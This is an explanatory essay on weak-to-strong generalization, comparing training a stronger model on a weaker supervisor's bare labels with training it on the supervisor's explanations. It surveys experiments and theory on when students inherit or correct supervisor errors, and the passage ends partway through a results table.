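# Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's explanations instead of bare labels

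## A weak supervisor, a stronger student, and what labels and explanations each supply

Weak-to-strong training means training a capable AI model, the student, on judgements from a less capable person or model, the supervisor. Researchers study it because people still have to train AI models, even as those models increasingly produce work that people cannot reliably check. Most of the research has used bare labels, which only mark an answer as right or wrong, or one response as better than another. A supervisor can also explain its judgements, but it is not obvious that explanations help. They might make the supervisor's intent clearer to the student, or they might teach it the supervisor's mistakes more thoroughly than labels alone would.

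Suppose a manager who cannot program has to grade an expert programmer's work. She can run the program and see whether the right things appear on the screen, but she cannot tell whether it also copies customer records somewhere it shouldn't. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem on a larger scale, in which an assistant model produces a million lines of complicated code and no human can reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. The manager's grades will still be right much of the time, but a model trained on them will also learn from the wrong ones.

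### Eliciting what the student already knows

The case for optimism rests on how language models are trained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus and picks up a wide range of abilities. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task through a much shorter round of training on chosen examples, and the supervisor's labels are used only at this stage.

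Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should, intuitively, also have some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels only have to elicit an ability the student already has, not teach a new one. They can do this by training the student to answer "is this what the user wanted?" rather than some other question about code. The argument applies only to tasks where pretraining has given the student the relevant ability, since weak labels can't elicit an ability the student lacks.

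An obvious objection is also that fine-tuning rewards the student for matching the supervisor's labels, errors included, and not for improving on them. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a late-2025 forum post with the same title as the original paper, calls the method "reverse distillation" because a large model learns to imitate a small one, instead of the other way around. The post compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos, who still learns the subject because the typos fit no pattern the reader would consider. It adds that this should stop working if the student is strong enough and has enough data, because it could then learn the errors too.

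### The 2023 experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to test in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They used the following procedure for the language tasks.

1. They split each dataset in half, keeping related items (two items about the same question, for instance) in the same half.
2. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half with ground truth, meaning the correct answers. This model became the weak supervisor.
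3. The supervisor labelled the second half. Its labels were "soft": a probability for each class, such as 70% yes, rather than a flat verdict.
4. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
5. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling.

Without the split, the supervisor would be labelling items whose answers it had already seen. The student gets a correct answer only where the supervisor happens to supply one. Even the decision about when to stop a training run depended on agreement with the weak labels. The researchers checked against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, but they kept GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

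They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student scores 72% after training on the supervisor's labels. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on correct labels, and a negative value means it did worse than its supervisor.

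The PGR can make a method look more effective than it is. Suppose the same student already scored 70% from a plain prompt, before any weak supervision. The supervisor's labels then added only 2 points, but the PGR is still 0.6. Any reported PGR should therefore appear alongside the student's score before weak supervision. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some large students did worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's labels than they did without that training. The PGR is also sensitive to noise when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, one point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.5.

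Comparing explanations with labels also requires choosing a ceiling. A student trained on correct answers with good explanations may beat one trained on correct answers alone, so a ceiling from bare labels can be too low. Burns and colleagues faced a similar problem when they gave the student an extra round of training on task text, and they gave the ceiling model the same extra round before computing the ratio.

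The tests covered 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a human preferred. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were close in size. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to how developers align chatbots, and there students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

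The researchers also added a term to the training loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The field has advanced since those founding results. *Trust Functions* (2026), for example, describes a network that predicts from the supervisor's internal states which of its labels are correct. The student trains on the trusted labels and can then supervise a larger student. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls weak-to-strong generalization a "workhorse" for studying imperfect supervision. Researchers still disagree about why students become more accurate than the labels they train on. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), in existing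 theories the student typically has some structural advantage, such as greater capacity or early stopping, and it is unclear whether any such advantage is necessary.

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two ways in which their setup may be easier than the real problem. Future models will have been trained on vast amounts of human writing and will be good at predicting what a human would say, so they may imitate a human supervisor more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model. GPT-4 had also probably seen many of the test tasks in some form during pretraining, which would make its ability unusually easy to elicit. Imitation seems to me an even greater concern with explanations, since a paragraph of someone's reasoning gives a model far more to imitate than a yes or a no.

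### How an explanation can enter the training

An explanation is text that states why an answer is right or an action is good. It may be a rationale (a short reason attached to one label), a step-by-step solution, a critique of something the student wrote, or a principle with the reasons behind it. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, while an explanation may run to hundreds of tokens (word-sized pieces of text). What the student learns from an explanation depends on where it is used in training.

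In the table, x is the task, y is the supervisor's label, and r is the supervisor's explanation. P is the probability the student assigns, and the loss is the quantity training minimizes. The weights β and λ set the relative importance of the two parts of a loss.

| Form of training | Loss | Must the student write the explanation at test time? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare label | −log P(y given x) | There is none |
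| Explanation before the answer | −log P(r given x) − β log P(y given x, r) | Yes |
| Explanation after the answer | −log P(y given x) − log P(r given x, y) | No, it can stop at the answer |
| Explanation as a separate auxiliary target | −log P(y given x) − λ log P(r given x) | No |
| Explanation as input or context | −log P(y given x, r) | No, but something else must supply it |
| Documents before other training | −log P(d) for each document d, then the bare-label loss | No |
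| Critique c of the student's own answer a | Sum over the tokens of a: KL(P(next token given x, a so far) ‖ P(next token given x, c, a so far)) | No |

When the explanation comes before the answer, the student learns to write out its reasoning and then answer based on it. *BRIDGE* (2025) gives the training loss for this order. At test time the student relies on reasoning it wrote itself. *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking* (2024) objects that the answer comes to depend more on the rationale than on the question, so a minor error or even irrelevant content in the rationale can make the answer wrong. The students in that paper were smaller than their teachers and more prone to such errors. A stronger student should make fewer of them, but in the weak-to-strong case it has learned how to reason from a weaker supervisor's explanations.

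When the explanation comes after the answer, it can affect the answer only through training, because training that improves the explanation changes the same parameters that produce the answer. *Boosting LLM Translation Skills without General Ability Loss via Rationale Distillation* (2024) cites a finding by Wadhwa and colleagues that distillation works better when the rationale follows the answer. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) removed the loss on the answer and trained only on the justification that follows it. Direct answers improved in about 91% of the settings they tested, though the justifications came from the model itself, so no weak supervisor was involved. Instructing models to answer and then justify, without any training, had already helped in about 85% of settings.

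*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains the student to produce the rationale as a separate target from the label. A short prefix before each question asks for one or the other, and the same model learns both tasks. The student writes the rationale from the question alone. At test time the user asks only for the label.

When explanations are used **as input**, the student reads them and never has to reproduce them, but every new question then needs its own explanation. Hsieh and colleagues rejected this design because the large model that writes the explanations would still be needed after training. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Hase and Bansal (2021) add that people's free-form explanations often give away the label, so an apparent gain may just come from a human having supplied the answer. They preferred to retrieve explanations written for earlier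 examples. *CritICL* (2026) applies a similar idea without any training, by prompting the stronger model with critiques matched to a small model's typical failures.

Explanations can be given in documents that aren't tied to any particular example. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) took pretrained models, trained them on synthetic documents about how a model should behave and why, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes the same order of training for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

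In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answers a question and a weak model writes a critique of the answer. The strong model, when shown the critique, then acts as teacher to the same model without it. Training moves the student's next-token predictions towards the teacher's, which stay fixed during the update. The KL divergence in the table measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are. The critique's tokens are never training targets, so the student does not learn to write like the weak model.

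Critiquing is also easier than labelling, because someone who cannot solve a problem may still usefully point out that a boundary case needs checking. But Jin and colleagues trained only on critiques that led to a correct revision, and selecting those requires access to correct answers, which a weak supervisor does not fully have.

### Ambiguous labels and wrong labels

A supervisor's labels can fall short in two ways, and an explanation has a different job in each.

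Supervision is ambiguous when every label is correct but more than one rule fits them all. Li and colleagues give the example of a model trained on chats that express preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences are equally consistent with a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, and no wider value at all. More cheese data of the same kind would not show which interpretation is intended, but a sentence of explanation could. In their experiment, different background documents led models with identical cheese data to different values.

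Random errors in a weak supervisor's labels are less harmful than systematic ones, because they have no pattern for the student to learn. Burns and colleagues warn that a student may learn to imitate systematic errors if they are easy to pick up. They note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

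The problems combine in the manager's grades. Her approvals of ordinary programs are correct, but they fit both "the program does what the user asked" and "the screen looks right". Then she approves a program that looks right but leaks customer records. That label is wrong, and it also makes the wrong rule the better fit, because only "the screen looks right" is now consistent with all her grades.

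Suppose the supervisor explains her label by writing "approved, everything displays correctly". On the ordinary programs, this reason explicitly states the wrong rule. A student that knows more than she does might recognise that the reason is poor and discount it, or might take it as the clearest statement yet of what she rewards. Losses that use the explanation as a target reward the student for reproducing a bad reason just as they do for a good one. Evidence that explanations help when the labels are correct is therefore a poor guide to what happens when they are wrong.

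### From highlighted phrases to chains of thought

Most of the older evidence concerns correct labels. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) addresses a version of the ambiguity problem. Thousands of features in a film review could account for its being positive, and the label does not identify which ones mattered, so annotators highlighted the phrases that did. The researchers made copies of each review with highlighted phrases deleted, and required their classifier to be less confident about a copy than about the original. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for most annotators. *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) added a statistical model of how an annotator who knows the true rule chooses what to highlight, so that the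 highlights could be used as evidence about the rule.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) first collected free-text explanations at scale, in *e-SNLI*. The underlying dataset has about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labeled for whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the label is contradiction, and the worker explained that holding a stick uses the hands. Part of the appeal was that explanations are hard to get right by exploiting quirks of the data. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair could use such quirks to get 66 of 100 labels right, but it got only about 7 of 100 explanations right.

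Training on explanations did not improve accuracy. A model that learned to predict the label and then explain it scored 83.96%, against 84.01% for one that learned labels alone. When the model had to write the explanation first and derive the label from it, accuracy fell to between 81% and 82%, although more of the explanations were correct in hand-graded samples.

In *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), Wiegreffe and Marasović listed 65 datasets of highlights, free-text explanations and structured explanations, more than 90% of them produced by people. Hase and Bansal reviewed the work that used natural-language explanations as extra targets and found that none of it improved task performance. Their own retrieval method solved an artificial task with over 95% accuracy, while models without explanations stayed below 65%, but it gained nothing on three real datasets. They suggested that for some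 tasks a pretrained model may already have, or be able to infer, any information a person could put in an explanation. This matches the elicitation argument, in that the more information the student already has, the less an explanation can add beyond specifying the task.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a large model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, then made explanations easy to collect. Hsieh and colleagues gathered rationales from PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and trained far smaller models on them. A small model trained with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI data beat ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset. Explanations therefore gave a clear gain on the same dataset where Camburu and colleagues had found none.

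In each of these studies the explainer had an advantage that a weak supervisor lacks. PaLM was far larger than its students. The e-SNLI workers saw the correct label before writing their explanations, and the 2007 annotator highlighted phrases in support of verdicts already known to be right. Zaidan and colleagues also ran a small side test in which annotators had to choose the verdict as well. In four places, one annotator marked a passage as grounds for a positive verdict, while another wrongly chose a negative verdict and marked part of the same passage to support it.

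## How a student trained on labels gets past its supervisor's errors

If a supervisor labels 1,000 programs as acceptable or unacceptable and gets a random 200 wrong, a student that can already recognise acceptable programs will match the other 800 labels by answering correctly. To match more, it would have to memorise individual mistakes, because the mistakes follow no rule. If training stops before that happens, the student is right about nearly every program, although it matches only 80% of the labels.

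Suppose instead that all 200 mistakes are programs that look right on the screen but leak customer records, like the one the manager approved. The rule "approve whatever looks right" then matches all 1,000 labels, while correct answers match only 800. Training therefore teaches the student to repeat all of its supervisor's mistakes, even though the supervisor is 80% accurate in both cases.

Whether a student gets past its supervisor's errors depends partly on its pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at successive points in pretraining. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, but the ability to do so appeared abruptly in later ones. In the paper's mathematical model, a student that starts from random parameters learns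 almost nothing about a hard concept from a limited amount of data, even when the labels are correct. A pretrained student in the model starts close enough to the right answer for weak labels to bring it closer, but the supervisor's bias limits how close it gets.

### How much students imitate

Burns and colleagues measured imitation by the share of test questions on which student and supervisor gave the same answer. If a supervisor is 70% accurate and the student agrees with it only where it is right, they agree on at most 70% of questions. Any agreement above that has to come from shared mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying some errors.

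Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. This is odd, because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it trains on. The researchers tentatively suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. Like their other results, this finding may not carry over to future models supervised by people.

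Students also copied more of the supervisor's errors as training went on. In reward modelling, when students were much larger than their supervisors, the students' accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell well before they had finished one pass through the data. They were learning patterns in the supervisor's errors, not overfitting in the ordinary way to repeated examples, since they had seen each example at most once.

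Stopping at the best moment would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. But finding that moment requires correct answers. Stopping based on agreement with the weak labels still left language students about 10 points short of the ideal. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plentiful data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can then get worse if trained for too long.

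### Rewarding confident disagreement

The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced works against this drift by making the student's own opinion part of its training target:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w(x) is the supervisor's, and f̂(x) is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student first learns the task from the labels and later relies more on its own predictions. The cutoff for rounding moves so that exactly half of each batch rounds to yes, which suits datasets with equal numbers of yes and no answers.

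The formula is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's own rounded prediction. If the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, the student's prediction rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. This target makes the student slightly more confident, whereas plain fine-tuning would have pulled it down towards 0.3.

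The large rise in PGR reported earlier came with less copying. Agreement fell mainly on questions where the supervisor was wrong, and the advantage of ideal stopping shrank from about 15 points to 5. In a few settings, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels they had trained on. But the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. It also reinforces any answer the student is confident in, so it should help only where the student is mostly right when it confidently disagrees with its supervisor.

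### Errors that are costly to copy

A student might also fail to copy an error because copying it would force the student to make other errors. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built a theory on this idea and tested it with a crude supervisor. The supervisor labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" more often than "horrible", and negative if it contains "horrible" more often. Otherwise it gives no label.

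A negative review calls a film an incredible waste of time, and the rule labels it positive. A paraphrase that calls the film a horrible waste of time gets the correct label, negative. If the student treats paraphrases alike, it can't match both labels, so copying the mistake on the first review means getting the second one wrong. A student that only counts words can match every label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and it can do so without learning anything about any other review.

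Lang and colleagues call the first effect *pseudolabel correction*, a pseudolabel being a label that comes from a model or rule instead of from the truth. How much correction to expect depends on how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled examples are connected, which they measure with an expansion number c. Take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled reviews that the student also gets right. If the set makes up 90% of the correctly labelled reviews, its paraphrases must cover at least 0.9 × c of the mislabelled ones. A student that answers consistently across paraphrases will then get those right too. For each true class, this leads to the bound

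student error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c) + a penalty for inconsistency

where α now stands for the share of the supervisor's labels that are wrong. A large c makes the middle term negative, so the student's error can fall below α.

The experiment trained a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numerical features. The results differed sharply between the two kinds of review:

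| True class of the review | Supervisor's error | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.848 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.497 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. The bounds, which come from a slightly tighter version of the formula, predicted both outcomes. This is encouraging for the theory, but the evidence comes from one small task, and the measurements of c are approximate because finding the worst-connected set of reviews is computationally intractable.

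Under the theory, a student can also learn to label examples that the supervisor skipped, an effect called *coverage expansion*. A review with neither keyword may be a close paraphrase of several reviews that have one, so a consistent student can apply their label to it. On the unlabelled reviews, the student's error was 16% for negative ones and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Human supervisors could likewise decline to label cases they don't understand and still get useful answers on some of them.

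### Misfit as a measure of improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the improvement. Misfit is how far the trained student still disagrees with the supervision it trained on. For tasks where the answer is a number and error is the average squared difference, they proved that

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

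If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. These are mean squared errors, so 0.20 does not mean that one answer in five is wrong.

The proof treats each possible set of answers to the questions as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some points, and training takes it to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. The truth is assumed to be reachable too. At the student's point, the angle between the direction to the supervisor and the direction to the truth must be at least 90 degrees. Otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the closest reachable point. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth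 is then at least the squared distance from student to truth plus the squared distance from student to supervisor, so 0.20 is at least the student's error plus 0.08.

This argument assumes that the reachable predictors form a convex set, which means that any blend of two reachable predictors is also reachable. That holds when fine-tuning changes only the model's last linear layer, but generally not when it changes the whole network. The argument also assumes that the student has fitted the labels as closely as it can, so the bound doesn't cover misfit that comes from ignoring the labels or stopping training early. If the student can reproduce the supervisor exactly, the misfit is zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement.

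Charikar and colleagues relax the assumption that the student can represent the truth perfectly, but this adds an error term that grows with √ε, where ε is the lowest error the student could reach. If ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1 before any constant factor, which would cancel the 0.08 in the example. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) criticises bounds of this type for leaving such residual terms largely implicit, which makes it hard to tell when the bounds guarantee an improvement. It also criticises them for not explaining why a larger student is usually necessary.

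### Reverse KL and noisy labels

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, obtained a similar guarantee for classification by changing the training loss. The value of a KL divergence depends on which of the two sets of probabilities comes first. With w for the supervisor's probabilities and f for the student's, summed over the possible answers,

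forward KL = Σ w log(w/f)

reverse KL = Σ f log(f/w)

Standard fine-tuning on soft labels amounts to minimising forward KL, which heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an answer to which the supervisor gives some. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's own probability, so the student can concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions and mostly disregard the less likely alternatives. Again assuming a convex set of reachable predictors that includes the truth, the researchers proved that a student trained with reverse KL has a lower error than its supervisor, by at least the remaining disagreement between them, with both error and disagreement measured in KL.

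They tested the idea on reward modelling with small models. Reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of GPT-2 models and datasets, but some of the students trained with reverse losses still did worse than their supervisors, so the theorem's assumptions don't always hold in practice. The gains were small with larger models. When Qwen2.5-3B supervised Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy went from 95.07% to 95.28%, a difference within the variation between runs.

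Reverse KL's advantage was clearer with noisy labels. The researchers trained GPT-2-Medium on labels from the smallest GPT-2, after swapping the supervisor's preferences on part of the training data. With 30% of the preferences swapped, accuracy was 90.0% under reverse KL and 81.7% under forward KL. With half swapped, reverse KL did worse, at 45.4% against 54.0%, though labels that noisy carry almost no information about which response is better. Each figure comes from a single run.

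Resistance to noise does not imply resistance to a consistent bias. Forward and reverse KL are both lowest when the student copies the supervisor exactly, so training still pushes the student to reproduce any mistakes it can fit. Yao and colleagues warn that reverse KL may amplify a supervisor's biases, because it favours the answers the supervisor is most confident about.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

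Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters. They trained simple classifiers on the internal features that a GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The weak supervisors saw only some of the features. The student saw all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor perfectly, and it barely improved on the supervisors' accuracy. The researchers then made new labels by flipping correct answers at random until the labels were as accurate as the original supervisors. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

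When the researchers added random noise to labels from a supervisor whose mistakes were learnable, the student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It had learned the supervisor's mistakes but not the added noise.

Spurious correlations are a common source of learnable mistakes. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a supervisor may rely on the background and label a cow in a desert as a camel. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied how the student's improvement over its supervisor depends on the share of such unusual examples in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labels for the student. In their theory, the student always improves on its supervisor when the two shares are equal and there are enough labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the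 difference between the shares. With 40% unusual examples in the supervisor's data and 10% in the student's, the student can do worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets.

In experiments on four image datasets, giving the student a more balanced set of images surprisingly reduced its gain when the supervisor had trained on skewed data. More varied data, such as more cows in deserts, can teach the student to ignore the background, but only if the supervisor can label the added images correctly. Each cow the supervisor calls a camel gives the student further evidence that background decides the answer.

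Liu and colleagues got better results by training the student a second time, using only the examples on which it was most confident and a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the labels less. Accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, with average relative gains of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. With a skewed supervisor, part of the benefit came from dropping many of the unusual images. This raised accuracy even on the group of images where the student did worst, presumably because the supervisor had mislabelled so many of them.

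### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

If a student inherits only some of its supervisor's errors, the most accurate supervisor need not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out the consequences for a developer who has several weak supervisors and must decide how much weight to give each. Their student is linear, meaning that training it on a weighted average of labels gives the same result as averaging students trained on each set separately. In the simplest case, the supervisor's error splits into a part the student can represent, and so inherits, and a part it filters out:

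supervisor error = inherited part + filtered part

student error = inherited part + the error it would have even with correct labels

In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This can happen if the supervisor's error consists of a large part worth 4 and a small part worth 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. A student that inherits only the small part has an error of 3, while one that inherits only the large part has an error of 6, which is worse than its supervisor's. Weighting supervisors by accuracy can therefore give almost no weight to a valuable one whose errors are large but of a kind the student would have filtered out.

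The supervisors' predictions alone are not enough to tell which errors the student will inherit. Each prediction is the truth plus an error, and many combinations of the two give the same prediction. Comparing supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what errors they share. Li and Cai constructed two situations with identical unlabelled evidence. The student does worse than the first supervisor in one and better in the other, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to decide whether to train on that supervisor's labels.

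Some correct labels are therefore necessary, though perhaps not many. With m supervisors, choosing the weights requires estimating at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student's internal features are. In simulations, reliably judging which supervisors would help took 175 correct labels with 2 independent judgements and 749 with 256. When all the judgements depended on the same missing information, about 100 labels were enough for every number of judgements tested.

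Li and Cai also built a set of artificial supervisors and ranked them once by accuracy and once by value to the student. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. All their experiments are synthetic, and their mathematics does not cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. It is still unknown how often a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to its value in practice.

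### What an explanation could change

Adding an explanation to a label could change which mistakes the student can easily fit. If the film-review supervisor writes "positive, because it says incredible", the student no longer has to discover the keyword rule, and every mistake that results from the rule becomes easier to reproduce. If she writes "positive, because the reviewer would happily watch it again", she points to something that many correctly labelled reviews share. A student that has learned to look for this will find it harder to fit a positive label on a review that calls the film an incredible waste of time.

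Burns and colleagues showed the danger of making a supervisor easy to imitate by adding its verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then copy the verdict from the question, and average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 on the original questions to 0.046. A written explanation can reveal the verdict just as plainly, but it can also contain information about the task that a verdict doesn't. The effect of any kind of explanation therefore depends on whether it makes the supervisor's errors easier or harder for the student to fit.

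## How an explanation tells the student which rule is meant

The manager's approvals of ordinary programs fit both the intended rule and the rule "the screen looks right", so the student can't tell from the approvals alone which one is meant. But managers who follow different rules will give different reasons, even when they approve the same programs, so the student can use the reasons to identify the rule.

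### One reason against many labels

Suppose the student first assigns a probability of 0.30 to the intended rule, that the program does what the user asked, and 0.70 to the rule about the screen. The labels on ordinary programs are equally probable under both rules, so they don't change these probabilities. The supervisor then gives a reason. Whichever rule is right, she names it 80% of the time and the other rule 20% of the time.

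If she names the intended rule, Bayes' theorem puts the student's new belief in it at

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

If she names the rule about the screen, the belief becomes

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10

When the intended rule is right, the student ends up giving it a probability of about 0.52 on average. One unreliable sentence therefore helps the student more than any number of these labels could, although one time in five it leaves the student worse off than before. If the supervisor named the right rule only half the time, her reasons would not help the student choose between the rules.

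More explanations help only if their errors are independent. Five independent reasons that all name the intended rule would raise the student's belief in that rule to 0.998. But a manager who thinks a program's job is to look right will give the same wrong reason every time. If her five reasons are always all right or all wrong, the chance that they all name the right rule is still 80%, so the student's belief should be 0.63, the same as after one reason. A student that counted them as five separate pieces of evidence would do well four times out of five, but when the reasons were all wrong, it would put the probability of the intended rule at about 0.0004.

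Real supervisors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the manager has misunderstood the task, and that she also makes occasional random slips. Unlimited explanations would average out the slips and show the student which rule she believes is intended. There is a 90% chance that she is right, so the student's belief in the intended rule can't rise above about 0.79.

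Fine-tuning doesn't account for correlated mistakes in the explanations. The usual losses add a separate term for each explanation, which amounts to treating each one as independent evidence. Giving explanations less weight reduces their overall influence but doesn't correct for the correlation.

### Colour, shape or texture

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this idea almost directly in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions, to train agents to pick the odd one out from a group of objects in a simulated room. During training, the right object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by looking at only one of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique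 texture.

All the agents received the same rewards. Those trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature to pick up. Others also had to predict explanations, sentences about the objects and the agent's own choices that mentioned only one feature. More than 85% of the time, they chose by whichever feature their explanations mentioned. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect was large.

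None of the three features was more correct than the others, so the experiment shows that explanations can steer an agent towards whichever feature the explainer picks. Presumably they would work just as well for a supervisor who picked the wrong one. In Li and colleagues' cheese experiment, documents that explained general principles had a similar effect.

The agents started with no knowledge of language, but they could learn what a word like "triangle" referred to because shapes, colours and textures appeared in different combinations from one episode to the next. To predict "triangle" reliably, an agent had to register shapes. Lampinen and colleagues think that this changed the agent's internal representations, which the part of the network that chooses actions also uses.

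In related tasks that had one correct answer, the researchers varied whether agents received the explanations as input, predicted them, or did both. Receiving them as input didn't help. Agents that did both performed worse than agents that only predicted the explanations, probably because they could copy the explanation from input to output without learning anything about the objects. Burns and colleagues' students could similarly copy the supervisor's verdict when it appeared in the question.

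The content of the explanations also mattered. Randomly chosen explanations had no benefit. When explanations fitted the room but ignored what the agent was doing, agents learned the basic tasks more slowly and did not learn the hardest ones. Agents that learned to reconstruct the entire image still did poorly without explanations, even though an image contains far more information than a sentence.

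In the hardest tasks, the relevant feature changed from one episode to the next, and agents had to discover it. They could change an object's colour, shape or texture to find out which kind of difference earned a reward. Only agents that learned to predict explanations mastered these tasks. But when the researchers used only position and colour, the two easiest features, agents without explanations learned just as fast. In terms of the Bayesian example, a student whose starting beliefs already suit the task gains little from being told the rule.

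### Planted cues in text

A pretrained language model already understands the words of an explanation. Ludan, Meng and colleagues tested whether explanations could keep such a model from learning an irrelevant rule in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (2023). They selected 1,000 training examples for each task so that a meaningless cue always went with one label. In one version, every long text was labeled "true" and every short text "false". The labels were correct, so the student could match them all either by understanding the text or by measuring its length. The test examples kept their natural mix of lengths and labels, so length predicted the label poorly.

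The other cues in the table below were the tense of the first verb, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two groups a separate model had sorted the text into. The student was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. One version learned to give only the label, and another learned to write a human annotator's explanation and then the label.

| Task | Accuracy with no cue, labels only | Accuracy with no cue, with explanations | Average points lost to a cue, labels only | Average points lost to a cue, with explanations |
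|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI: does one sentence entail another? | 91.6% | 89.2% | 20.3 | 4.9 |
| CREAK: is a claim true? | 84.2% | 85.0% | 15.1 | 6.0 |
| SBIC: is a post offensive? | 79.0% | 75.0% | 11.2 | 4.7 |
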